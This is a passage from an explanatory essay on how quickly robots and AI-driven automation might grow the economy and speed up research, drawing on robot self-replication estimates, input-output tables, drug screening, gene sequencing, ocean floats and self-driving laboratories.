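That is too fast, because a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots had to cover the cost of a new factory within one year, the share would be ten times larger. New factories also take one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because they guess that half of a robot's cost is pay for engineers, managers and others whose work AI would do. They put less weight on this estimate than on the first.

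Both calculations use today's prices, but a robot could not keep earning $240,000 a year once hundreds of millions of others competed for the same work. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that such high returns would attract outside investors, so the number of robots could at first grow faster than their own earnings could fund.

### Learning from production

Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright described for aircraft in 1936, each doubling of a product's cumulative output lowers its unit cost by a constant percentage. If robots follow this pattern, each doubling will make them cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of robots doubles the growth rate, and they think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times to halve the cost.

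Suppose the first doubling takes a year and cumulative output doubles along with the number of robots. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would then take.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 years |
| No learning | 0% | 10 years |

The evidence for the range of one to five comes mostly from other industries. Chemicals needed between 1 and 10 doublings to halve in cost, and energy technologies between 2 and 10. The only figure for robots is 1, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. Learning curves may also overstate the effect of production on cost. When output grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls with cumulative output looks exactly like one that falls over time, so some of the progress attributed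 to production might have happened anyway.

Two of the comparison figures, the 3 for the whole economy and the 0.2 for computer chips, are values of β from Bloom and colleagues, not learning curves. Bloom and colleagues measured how much more research each advance needed. Using their values here means assuming that research effort grows in step with the number of robots. Some of the acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar attribute to making robots would then come from inventing better ones.

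### A calculation from 402 industries

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, excludes invention. He uses input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what every industry buys from every other. For example, aluminium smelters buy ore and electricity, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables give the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

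John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest constant rate at which such an economy can grow. Suppose an economy has 100 machines, each of which can spend a year either smelting a tonne of steel or turning a tonne of steel into one new machine. With 50 machines on each job, the economy makes 50 new machines a year. Any other split produces fewer, because either steel or machine-builders would sit idle. If five machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 45 per cent a year. If 20 of the machines make shoes instead, 80 are left to make steel and machines, and growth falls to 35 per cent.

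For hundreds of industries, the same balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of every industry's output. Ax is what the industries use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Von Neumann's rate is the highest g that some mix of outputs can sustain.

In the series behind the essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replaces every worker in the tables with robots and computing. He assumes a robot costs $30,000 and does $30 worth of work an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

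| Assumption added | Equipment used as much as now | Equipment used around the clock, with realistic downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays of 6 months for buildings and 1 month for equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The American economy takes decades to double, mainly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Extra factories would also be useless without workers to staff them. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1 to 17 per cent of output and construction from 5 to 20 per cent. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4 per cent of output, so the growth rate depends much more on how quickly industry can produce buildings, metal and machine tools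 than on how quickly it can produce robots.

In 1945, Leontief used his tables to project American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That success supports using the method for an economy that changes gradually. Binder applies it to an economy where machinery's share is 16 times larger, and nobody knows whether today's purchasing patterns would hold there.

Reinvesting only part of output slows growth a good deal but doesn't stop it. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect, partly because builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the average beam or cable sits unused for only three months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

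Binder uses an equation for a single industry to show that delays matter more as growth speeds up. For factories that would otherwise double in number every ten months, a six-month wait before each new one starts work raises the doubling time to 14 months. Making the factories ten times as productive would cut the doubling time to one month without the wait, but only to about three and a half months with it. The same limit applies to the learning curves above, where the later doublings take weeks or less.

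The existing economy would also need time to change what it makes. Binder finds that American energy output, his best single measure of the economy's size, could not double in the first two years. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, it doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. The economy would therefore reach the annual doubling rate only after several years of rebuilding.

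All of these figures assume that AI can already do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to that, and he does not predict when AI will reach that point. He argues that the automation of physical work would soon follow, because a system able to do every remote job would have learned the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot needs.

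### Robots in factories so far

The number of industrial robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025, according to IFR, and has more than doubled in seven years. At 9 per cent a year, it doubles every eight years. IFR expects annual installations to grow by about 7 per cent a year, from 655,000 robots in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. Both growth rates are far below an annual doubling, but they come from an economy in which people still do most of the work, so they cannot refute a calculation about a fully automated economy.

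Robots are spreading in the industries that make machines. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), China installed 59 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, and its metal and machinery industry installed 78,700 of them, 44 per cent more than the year before.

In January 2026, the IFR put the value of the world's robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, so if the two figures refer to the same year, the average robot cost about $31,000. That is close to Binder's $30,000, but his figure is for a humanoid that could replace a worker at almost any task. An industrial robot is usually an arm that someone must program for each job.

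Humanoids have barely entered factory work. About 7,000 full-size ones were sold in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most of their uses were specialised, people often had to operate them remotely, and the business case was weak, particularly in industry. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, but a low price does not offset the cost of paying someone to operate the robot.

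The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc already uses robots to make robots. At its Tsukuba machining plant, 13 groups of four to six robots load robot parts into machine tools. Cameras locate each part, and if a camera fails to detect one, the system tries again without stopping the line. According to Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories*, this machining runs unattended through nights and weekends. Robots also paint robot parts and carry out every step in making servo amplifiers, the units that power the motors.

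People still do some of the assembly. Fanuc describes automatic transport and testing for finished robots, but does not claim that robots assemble them. Workers and collaborative robots assemble the heavy parts of Roboshots, the moulding machines that make plastic parts for Fanuc's motors and amplifiers. Fanuc's machines therefore help make other machines, but people are involved at several points, and none of the company's examples includes mining the ore or building the factory.

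### Objections and replies

The most immediate doubt is whether robots' hands could do all this work. IFR lists robust manipulation among what humanoids still need. Binder replies that control has been the main obstacle. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples show that simple hands can do skilled work when a capable mind controls them. They are weaker evidence about speed, because people mostly used remote manipulators where they could not go themselves.

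Slower robots would reduce growth but not stop it. A robot that worked at a tenth of the assumed pace would cost about ten times as much per job. In Binder's pessimistic case, where robots and computing both cost ten times his central estimate, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if equipment is used as much as it is now. Binder plays this down, writing that a tenfold rise in cost would not affect growth significantly, but it cuts the growth rate by about two-fifths.

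A task that robots could not do at all would be a harder limit. Binder answers that if people were still needed for one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, after which growth stalls unless machines have learned the last task. The freed workers must also be able to learn the job, which is doubtful if the job is maintaining chip-making equipment. Aghion and colleagues describe the same crowding of people into the remaining research tasks.

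Some of Binder's readers worry about chips for another reason. One argued that money might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly, because its plants take so long to build. Binder replied that chips account for a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, though he had not studied them in detail and accepted that his tables might group them with other products. Even if chips are a small share of the cost, a shortage of them could still limit growth.

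Oil is the resource most likely to run short. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times larger would largely exhaust it. If the equipment ran around the clock, replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years, or to 1.5 years with solar panels and four-hour batteries. A reader objected that four hours of storage could not keep a grid reliable, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. The solar figure is therefore too optimistic. Metals are less of a problem than oil because mining is only about 1 per cent of output.

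Governments could also refuse to allow such growth. Binder accepts that regulation would slow it, but thinks a lasting ban is unlikely because any country that permitted the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Input-output tables provide no evidence for or against this political prediction.

One reader of the series questioned whether there would be enough demand, asking who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If production doubled every 20 months, it would reach ten times its present level in five and a half years. Demand could therefore support the first few doublings, if the people who wanted the goods could pay for them. After that, the case for growth relies more on rivalry, as companies and countries reinvest to avoid falling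 behind one another.

### From more robots to more inventions

A thousand times as many robots making the same goods would change the economy enormously without speeding up invention. Robots that build robots affect invention only if some of the extra output is used for research, which could happen in several ways.

| Link | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Robots build more robots and factories | Calculated | Calculated |
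| Making robots teaches people or machines to make them more cheaply | Calculated, from learning curves | Left out |
| More equipment allows more experiments | Mentioned | Left out |
| Prototypes and instruments become cheaper | Left out | Left out |
| More energy and computing speed up AI research | Mentioned | Left out |

More equipment would let laboratories run more experiments at the same time, but it would help little with projects whose steps must be done in order. Davidson and Hadshar expect some technologies to advance faster only after industry has expanded, because experiments in those fields need physical facilities.

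Cheaper prototypes would let designers test more ideas, but with diminishing returns. Suppose an engineer has $100,000 for gripper prototypes, and the quality of the designs follows a bell curve. At $5,000 each, the engineer can test 20, and the best will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If robots cut the price to $500, the engineer can test 200, but the best will on average be only about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. An engineer who learned from each test could do better, and a laboratory robot that also made its own test pieces would shorten the wait between tests.

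Fanuc's cabinet factory is a documented case of learning on the production line. The company's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes how it automated the cutting, bending, welding and painting of cabinets for robot controllers in 2000. Parts handling in the first building was inefficient, and small stoppages were common. A second building in 2011 had a new layout and robots with cameras. A third, opened in 2016, had 25 per cent more capacity than the second at a similar scale, and in 2022 Fanuc refitted the first building to produce 40 per cent more than the third. The last two steps raised capacity by 75 per cent in 11 years, or about 5 per cent a year. Fanuc learned where the problems were by running the robots, but it had to redesign the plant to solve them, and part of the final gain came from extra cutting machines.

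Past inventions have not always made it easier for machines to multiply. Binder calculates that the American economy's maximum rate of self-reproduction, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, companies invented ways to replace expensive workers with more and better equipment, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed for each tonne of steel. If robot labour were cheap, some of the older methods would be the better choice. Binder estimates that choosing again among known methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. To shorten it further, researchers would have to look for ways to save equipment and construction time, which companies had less reason to do while labour was the expensive input.

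## Earlier automation of research: drug screening, gene sequencing and robotic observers

Drug companies, genome centres and oceanographers automated much of their routine work between the 1980s and the 2000s, so any effect on their results has had decades to appear. Robots tested drugs hundreds of times faster, but each new drug still became more expensive to find. Cheap gene sequencing and robotic observers, however, made possible research that nobody could have done by hand.

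### How robots came to test drugs

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein in the body and change how it works. Ratti and Trist (2001) write that chemists used to find promising molecules by chance or by testing whatever compounds they had, often on animals. Technicians kept each compound dry in a vial, then weighed and diluted it by hand. *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* reports a rate of about 20,000 compounds a year for that work.

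High-throughput screening replaces the vials with plastic plates that hold 96 or more wells. In a typical screen, every well contains the protein and a chemical that glows when the protein is active. A robot adds a different compound to each well, a detector measures the light, and software picks out the wells where the light has changed. The compounds in those wells are called hits. Chemists alter the best hits to make them stronger and safer, and the most promising versions are tested in animals and then in people. The robot works through a fixed list of compounds, so this is laboratory automation rather than a self-driving laboratory.

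Pfizer's laboratory in Groton, Connecticut, began high-throughput screening in 1986 by adapting a system for testing fermentation broths. According to *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (2007), it tested 800 compounds a week at first and 7,200 a week by 1989. *Engineering biology and automation* gives a lower figure of 2,500 a week for the best laboratories of the early 1990s. At that rate, screening a collection of 250,000 compounds took two years. *Exploring chemical space for "druglike" small molecules in the age of AI* reports that robots later produced up to 100,000 data points a day. At one data point per compound, they could screen the same collection in less than three days.

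Some companies were slow to see the value of screening more compounds. Around 1990, few companies tested more than 10,000 compounds against a given protein, according to the industry news service Scrip. The biotechnology company OSI spent several years getting its screening robot to work reliably, and longer persuading drug companies that larger screens were worth paying for.

The screening robots soon ran short of compounds to test, which drove the early growth of combinatorial chemistry, as *Screening and identification of novel biologically active natural compounds* explains. The Hungarian chemist Árpád Furka had described the idea in a document notarised in 1982. Chemists usually made one compound at a time, but he proposed making and testing mixtures of hundreds or thousands. In *Combinatorial technology revitalized by DNA-encoding*, he recounts how his proposal became the "split and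 pool" method.

In split-and-pool synthesis, a chemist fixes a starting material to tiny beads, divides the beads into, say, 20 portions and attaches a different building block to each portion. The chemist then mixes all the beads together, divides them again and attaches the next set of building blocks. Each round multiplies the number of different molecules by 20, so four rounds produce 20^4, or 160,000, molecules from only 80 reactions. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

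A speaker at a 1996 symposium on laboratory robotics said that making compounds had always been the slow step in drug discovery, but that testing them now was (*Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*). At Pfizer, the slow step had already moved further along, to tests of how the body would break a compound down and how stable it was in blood serum. The company could put only 90 compounds a week through these tests that year.

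### Fewer new drugs for the money

In a 2012 paper, Jack Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the drug industry's research spending, adjusted for inflation. The result halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a fall of roughly a hundredfold. They called the pattern Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

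At that steady rate, drugs per dollar had already fallen about 20-fold by 1990, so robots can't have started the decline. Nor did they visibly stop it, since drugs per dollar fell by a further factor of about five between 1990 and 2010, when screening and combinatorial chemistry spread through the industry.

One reason is that testing compounds is an early step, and failures account for most of the cost of a new drug. A company that finds hits ten times faster saves little if the same proportion of its candidates still fail in patients. To reduce that cost, screening has to pick better candidates, which depends on how well the test predicts what happens in people.

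### A better test against a faster one

Scannell and Bosley judge a test by its predictive validity, the correlation between drug candidates' scores on the test and their effects in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In their model, test scores and true effects both follow bell curves. A company keeps the candidates that score above a bar. Testing more candidates lets it set a higher bar and still have something left. What matters is the share of the chosen candidates that would work:

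share that work = P(score above the bar and drug works) ÷ P(score above the bar)

Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients. The formula then gives the following shares.

| Correlation between test and patients | Keep the top 1 in 10,000 | Keep the top 1 in 100,000 | Keep the top 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% | 79% |

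A company that tests 10,000 compounds for each one it keeps, using a test with a correlation of 0.5, chooses well 35 per cent of the time. If it switches to a robotic test that handles a hundred times as many compounds but has a correlation of 0.4, its success rate is still 35 per cent, because the lower correlation cancels the benefit of the extra speed. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as small or be unable to detect it.

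Adding more tests is a poor way to make up for inaccurate ones. In another of their examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with results in patients and with the other tests, require screening 70 candidates to find one good one. Four tests require 22 candidates when the correlations are 0.9 and about 739 when they are 0.3. At 0.3, about half of the candidates that pass all four tests are still bad.

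Scannell and Bosley argue that tests may have become worse, even as laboratories improved, because the success of good tests led researchers to move on to diseases that lack them. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies used them to find effective drugs. Research then turned to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which no good test exists.

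Automation may have contributed too. The 96-well plate is much better suited to testing isolated proteins than animals, and it was one reason drug companies moved from testing on cells and animals to testing on single proteins. In the model, faster testing worsens the choice of candidates only when a company gives up a more predictive test to get it. Scannell and Bosley suspect that this happened often, partly because managers can count the compounds tested but can only guess at a test's predictive validity.

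Incentives also favour speed over better disease models. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, points out that a company can patent a new molecule, but once a better disease model has led to a success in patients, competitors can exploit the same mechanism without having paid for the model. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

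The arithmetic is sound, and Scannell and Bosley report that they often get similar results with distributions other than bell curves. Their claim that validity has declined is much less certain, and they offer it as a hypothesis. Nobody has measured the average correlation in 1960 and in 2010, and nobody could do so precisely without giving large numbers of untested compounds to patients. They reject the theory that researchers have already picked the low-hanging fruit, partly because it relies on the effort needed to find new drugs as evidence that the easy ones are gone. Their own theory risks similar circularity when someone concludes that a test is bad because the drugs it selected have failed.

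### Rival explanations, and drugs that screening did find

In his later essay, Scannell gives the most weight to competition from old drugs. When a drug's patent expires, it becomes much cheaper but works as well as before, so any new drug for the same disease has to beat it. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 per cent. This explanation differs from the idea in growth theory that discoveries get harder to find, since a better stomach medicine might be as easy to discover as ever but no longer be worth selling.

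A related explanation is that companies chose harder problems. A study summarised in the National Pharmaceutical Council's *The Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D* found that the decline coincided with a shift in investment towards untreated diseases and untried biological mechanisms, where the risk of failure is high.

Companies may also have targeted the wrong proteins. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes a review of 57 drug projects, more than two thirds of which ended because their results differed in major ways from the published findings they were based on. Another team tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six. Screening robots can't correct a poor choice of protein, because they find molecules that attach to the wrong protein as efficiently as molecules that attach to the right one.

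The measure has flaws. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s tried drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people today, and the FDA did not then require the evidence it now does to approve a drug. Part of the fall is therefore due to safer research and stronger evidence.

Screening looks more successful when individual drugs are traced back to their origins. By 1992 it supplied the starting molecules for about 40 per cent of Pfizer's discovery projects. Of 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 whose starting molecule is known, 19 came from high-throughput screening. *HTS and hit finding in academia* names two HIV treatments, maraviroc and Viramune, among screening's successes. *Where Do Recent Small Molecule Clinical Development Candidates Come From?* traced 66 compounds that reached clinical development and found that 29 per cent began in random screening and 43 per cent began as variations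 on known compounds.

Combinatorial chemistry took longer to produce a drug. *Mixture-Based Combinatorial Libraries from Small Individual Peptide Libraries* identifies the first as sorafenib, a cancer drug approved in 2005, which was 23 years after Furka's document.

These counts show that screening produced drugs, but not how many extra drugs. Many large companies closed their natural-product programmes in the 1990s and early 2000s because they expected screening and combinatorial chemistry to do better. According to *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery*, those programmes had supplied starting points for drugs against cancer, infections, high cholesterol and the rejection of transplanted organs. Some of the 19 drugs may have taken the place of drugs the closed programmes would have found.

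The long decline ended around 2010. The FDA had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year and now approves about twice as many, and drugs per dollar have risen modestly. More of the new drugs treat rare diseases and so have fewer potential patients. Scannell credits genetics, which lets researchers identify patients whose disease has a single, simple cause and build a test around that cause. This supports his view that better tests matter more than faster ones. But robotic screening may also have helped, because drugs took up to ten years to get from the laboratory to the market. A compound that a robot picked out in the late 1990s could have arrived at about the time the trend turned.

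### Reading DNA

The genetics behind that upturn depended on cheap sequencing, which means reading the order of the four chemical letters in DNA. In 1977 Frederick Sanger published the method that dominated the field for thirty years. A chemist makes many copies of a piece of DNA, and each copy stops growing at a random point. Sorting the copies by length in a gel shows which letter comes at each position. At first people marked the copies with radioactivity and read the letters by eye from X-ray film.

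Machines took over gene sequencing in stages. In 1987 Applied Biosystems began to sell a sequencer that used four coloured dyes, one for each letter of DNA, with a laser to detect them and a computer to record the result. Technicians still had to pour the gels and load the samples. By the late 1990s, new machines ran the copied DNA through 96 hair-thin tubes. These machines refilled and loaded the tubes themselves, so they could work around the clock with little attention. At the large centres of the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, robots also picked the bacterial colonies that carried the DNA and prepared the samples.

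The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds since 2001. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell very unevenly, from about $95 million in September of that year to about $500 in 2022, the last year in the series, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*.

| Period | Method | Cost of a human genome | Fall |
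|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | Sanger's method on automatic machines | $95 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold in six years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | Switch to reading many fragments at once | $7.1 million to $7,700 | About 900-fold in four years |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | Improved versions of the newer method | $7,700 to $525 | About 15-fold in ten and a half years |

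During the first of these periods the chemistry stayed much the same, so better automation alone could have produced at most the 13-fold fall. Some of that fall came from larger operations and smaller doses of expensive chemicals. The steep fall came with a new chemistry. In the most successful version, the machine fixes millions of DNA fragments to a glass surface and copies each one into a small cluster. It then washes dyed nucleotides, the letters of DNA, over the surface and photographs it after each letter attaches. Each wash lets the machine read one more letter of every fragment, whereas the older machines needed a separate tube for each sample.

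The contributions of robotics and chemistry are hard to separate completely, because the newer method still needs a machine to pump the liquids and take the pictures hundreds of times. But the largest saving came from no longer having to handle each fragment separately, rather than from handling each one faster. Split-and-pool chemistry achieved its gains in the same way.

More recent prices come from manufacturers and leave out some costs. In 2022 Illumina, which then had about 80 per cent of the market, announced machines that it said would cut the cost of sequencing a genome from about $600 to $200, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022). Complete Genomics, a rival manufacturer, says in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* that companies are competing to get below $100. It also explains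 that the "$1,000 genome" price covered only the chemicals, not labour, sample preparation, analysis, data storage or the machine itself.

Cheap sequencing changed what researchers could attempt. In 2023 UK Biobank, a British health study, released the genomes of nearly half a million volunteers. Sequencing them would have cost about $47 trillion at the 2001 price, more than a year's output of the American economy, and about $260 million at the 2022 price. Researchers also pieced together a draft Neanderthal genome from ancient bone in 2010, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they tracked new variants of the virus as they spread.

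Sequencing also became part of drug screening. In a DNA-encoded library, chemists attach a strand of DNA to each molecule as a barcode recording how they made it. They mix the whole library with a protein, wash away the molecules that do not stick, and sequence the barcodes of those that do. *On-DNA photochemical methods for expanding DNA-encoded library (DEL) chemical space* puts the number of compounds in one such experiment at millions to billions. The collections that most large drug companies screen with robots hold between half a million and four million. Sequencing is therefore a method of invention by Griliches's standard, because people use it to look for other new things.

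### Floats and space probes

Automated drug screening and sequencing took over work that people were already doing. Robots have also made observations where people could seldom or never go. An Argo float, an instrument about as tall as a person, drifts through the ocean a kilometre below the surface. Every ten days it sinks to two kilometres, then measures temperature and salinity as it rises, sends the results to a satellite and sinks again. An international programme began releasing the floats in 1999 and had 3,000 at work by late 2007.

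Before Argo, oceanographers had to lower instruments from ships. In about a century they collected roughly half a million profiles of temperature and salt to a depth of one kilometre, but only about 200,000 to a depth of two. Argo now has about 4,000 floats, each of which records a profile every ten days. Together they produce about 146,000 profiles a year, so they match the number that ships collected to two kilometres in less than a year and a half.

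The floats also collect data from nearly everywhere in every season, whereas ships kept mostly to the northern hemisphere and established routes, and avoided the Southern Ocean in winter. Scientists use the data to work out how much heat the ocean is absorbing, and forecasters use them in weather and seasonal models. Standard floats descend only to two kilometres, so they leave about half of the ocean's volume unmeasured.

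Probes did something similar for the planets, and Mars shows how much coverage can matter. Before 1965 astronomers had only blurred views through telescopes. In July of that year Mariner 4 flew past and sent back 21 complete pictures, covering about 1 per cent of the surface. They showed craters, and many scientists concluded Mars was a dead world like the Moon. Mariner 9 went into orbit in 1971 and sent more than 7,000 pictures, covering about 85 per cent of the planet. These revealed giant volcanoes, a canyon system thousands of kilometres long and channels that water seemed to have carved.

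Astronomers knew of five moons of Uranus before Voyager 2 passed the planet in 1986, and its pictures revealed ten more. Cockburn and colleagues argue that robots, with the exception of space probes, have not changed how research is done, and the exception looks justified. People still had to interpret the pictures. In 1979, Linda Morabito, an engineer on the Voyager team, discovered the first active volcano beyond Earth when she noticed a faint plume at the edge of Jupiter's moon Io in a picture taken for navigation.

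### Why the results differ, and what history cannot separate

Taking more measurements helps research much more when they measure what researchers want to know. Ocean floats and gene sequencers do this by recording water temperature and reading the letters of DNA. A drug screen measures whether a molecule affects a protein in a plastic well, but the company wants to know whether the molecule will help a patient. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, float and sequencer measurements have a correlation close to 1 with what their users want to know, while the correlation for many drug screens is far lower.

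The cases also differ in how much work followed the automated step. A temperature profile is useful almost as soon as it arrives, while a drug candidate needs years of chemistry, animal tests and trials. Robots sped up only some of that work.

Drug research looks less successful than gene sequencing or ocean floats partly because it is measured by approved drugs per dollar, which come at the end of a long process, while the other two are measured by the genomes and ocean profiles they produce. Drug screening also did very well if measured by the number of compounds tested. Sequencing had led to few new drugs per dollar before 2010, although its cost had already fallen more than 1,000-fold since 2001.

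Company accounts do not establish how much the robots contributed. In *Superior productivity*, a collection from the early 1990s, a research director at Sandoz said that robots had sped up drug discovery and made the laboratory more creative. The collection also reports that Pfizer's automated tablet testing had fallen short of expectations. Both accounts are impressions from people who had bought the machines, and neither includes a comparison with a laboratory that did not use them.

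The historical figures also lack such a comparison. The large drug companies took up robots, combinatorial chemistry and genetics within a few years of one another, and over the same period the companies also changed which diseases they worked on. Between 1990 and 2010, drugs per dollar fell about fivefold. The robots may have made no difference while other changes caused the whole fall, or they may have doubled the number of drugs per dollar while other changes cut it tenfold. Both explanations fit the data equally well. Only a comparison of laboratories that worked on the same problem at the same time, some with robots and some without, could show which is right.

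## Controlled comparisons: how many experiments self-driving laboratories save

Researchers have made small controlled comparisons, usually keeping the equipment, materials and goal the same and changing only who or what chooses the next experiment. The results therefore measure the effect of the program's choices much more than that of the robot arm, and they cover single searches rather than all of a laboratory's work.

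### How the software chooses an experiment

Nearly all self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation to choose experiments. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), the method suits them because it was designed for searches in which each test is costly and only a few are possible.

The program starts by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of any untested recipe and gives a margin of uncertainty. The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its predictions are less certain for recipes unlike those the laboratory has tested. The program then scores the untested recipes with a rule that favours both good predicted results and large uncertainty. The laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score, and the program refits the model with the new result included.

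A common scoring rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) ÷ σ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ is its uncertainty and b is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

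Suppose the best yield so far is 60 per cent. Recipe A is a small change to a recipe that worked, while recipe B is unlike anything the laboratory has tried.

| | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 62% | 1 point | 2.0 points |
| Recipe B | 56% | 10 points | 2.3 points |
| A recipe similar to B, after B yields 50% | 51% | 3 points | 0.001 points |

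The program picks B, despite its lower predicted yield, because B has a fair chance of yielding much more than 60 per cent. If B yields only 50 per cent, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes, and the uncertainty in those predictions shrinks. The scores of those recipes fall almost to zero, and the program tests A next.

Xu, Zhang and Luo (2025) describe a real search of this kind in *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers*. Their polymer comes out of solution when it warms past a certain temperature, and adding salt lowers that temperature. They wanted a mixture of two salts that would lower it to 26 °C. After they had measured 13 mixtures, the program picked three more in turn. These gave 24.55 °C, 25.76 °C and 26.08 °C, and the last was close enough. In another search, aimed at 25 °C, the program had already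 hit the target when it picked a mixture from a region where the model was uncertain. That mixture and the next one missed, but the third gave 25.04 °C.

The program found the right mixture in 16 tests, but Xu and colleagues did not repeat the search with a different method for comparison, so they could not show that the program saved experiments. A chemist who plotted the 13 starting results on a graph might have found a suitable mixture just as quickly.

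### The acceleration and enhancement factors

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed the studies that did include a reference. These studies mostly report one of two measures:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference needs to reach a target ÷ experiments the tested strategy needs

enhancement factor = best result of the tested strategy after n experiments ÷ best result of the reference after n experiments

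The most common reference is random search, which is easy to analyse. If a share p of all the options is good enough, the chance that n random tests all miss is (1 − p)^n. Following Adesiji and colleagues, one can set that chance to one half to find how many tests a typical random search needs:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Random sampling takes 69 experiments to have an even chance of finding one of the best 1 per cent of options. A program with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

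The acceleration factor is small for easy targets, because random search finds a middling recipe almost as fast as any other method, and it grows as the target gets harder. In one set of tests on the toughness of small plastic structures, the factor was 18 or 56, depending on which result served as the target. Both factors seem to count every test on the reference grid, where the experimenters tested each of 600 designs three times. If so, a grid with one test per design would have given factors a third as large.

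The enhancement factor can never exceed the best possible result divided by the median one, so a low value may mean only that most recipes are nearly as good as the best. It also depends on the units. If a program finds a material that withstands 40 °C and random search finds one that withstands 20 °C, the factor is 2, but in kelvin (313 and 293) it is 1.07. Adesiji and colleagues consider the acceleration factor the better measure for comparing programs.

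### Saving experiments and running them faster

Neither factor includes the speed of the machine. The table gives the total time to reach the best 1 per cent of options if an experiment takes four hours by hand and one hour with a robot.

| | Random choice, 69 experiments | Program chooses, 12 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 276 hours | 48 hours |
| With a robot | 69 hours | 12 hours |

The program makes the search about six times faster and the robot makes it four times faster, so together they make it 23 times faster. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University, who has proposed standard measures for these laboratories, lists the speed of each experiment and the efficiency of the search separately, Lab Manager reports.

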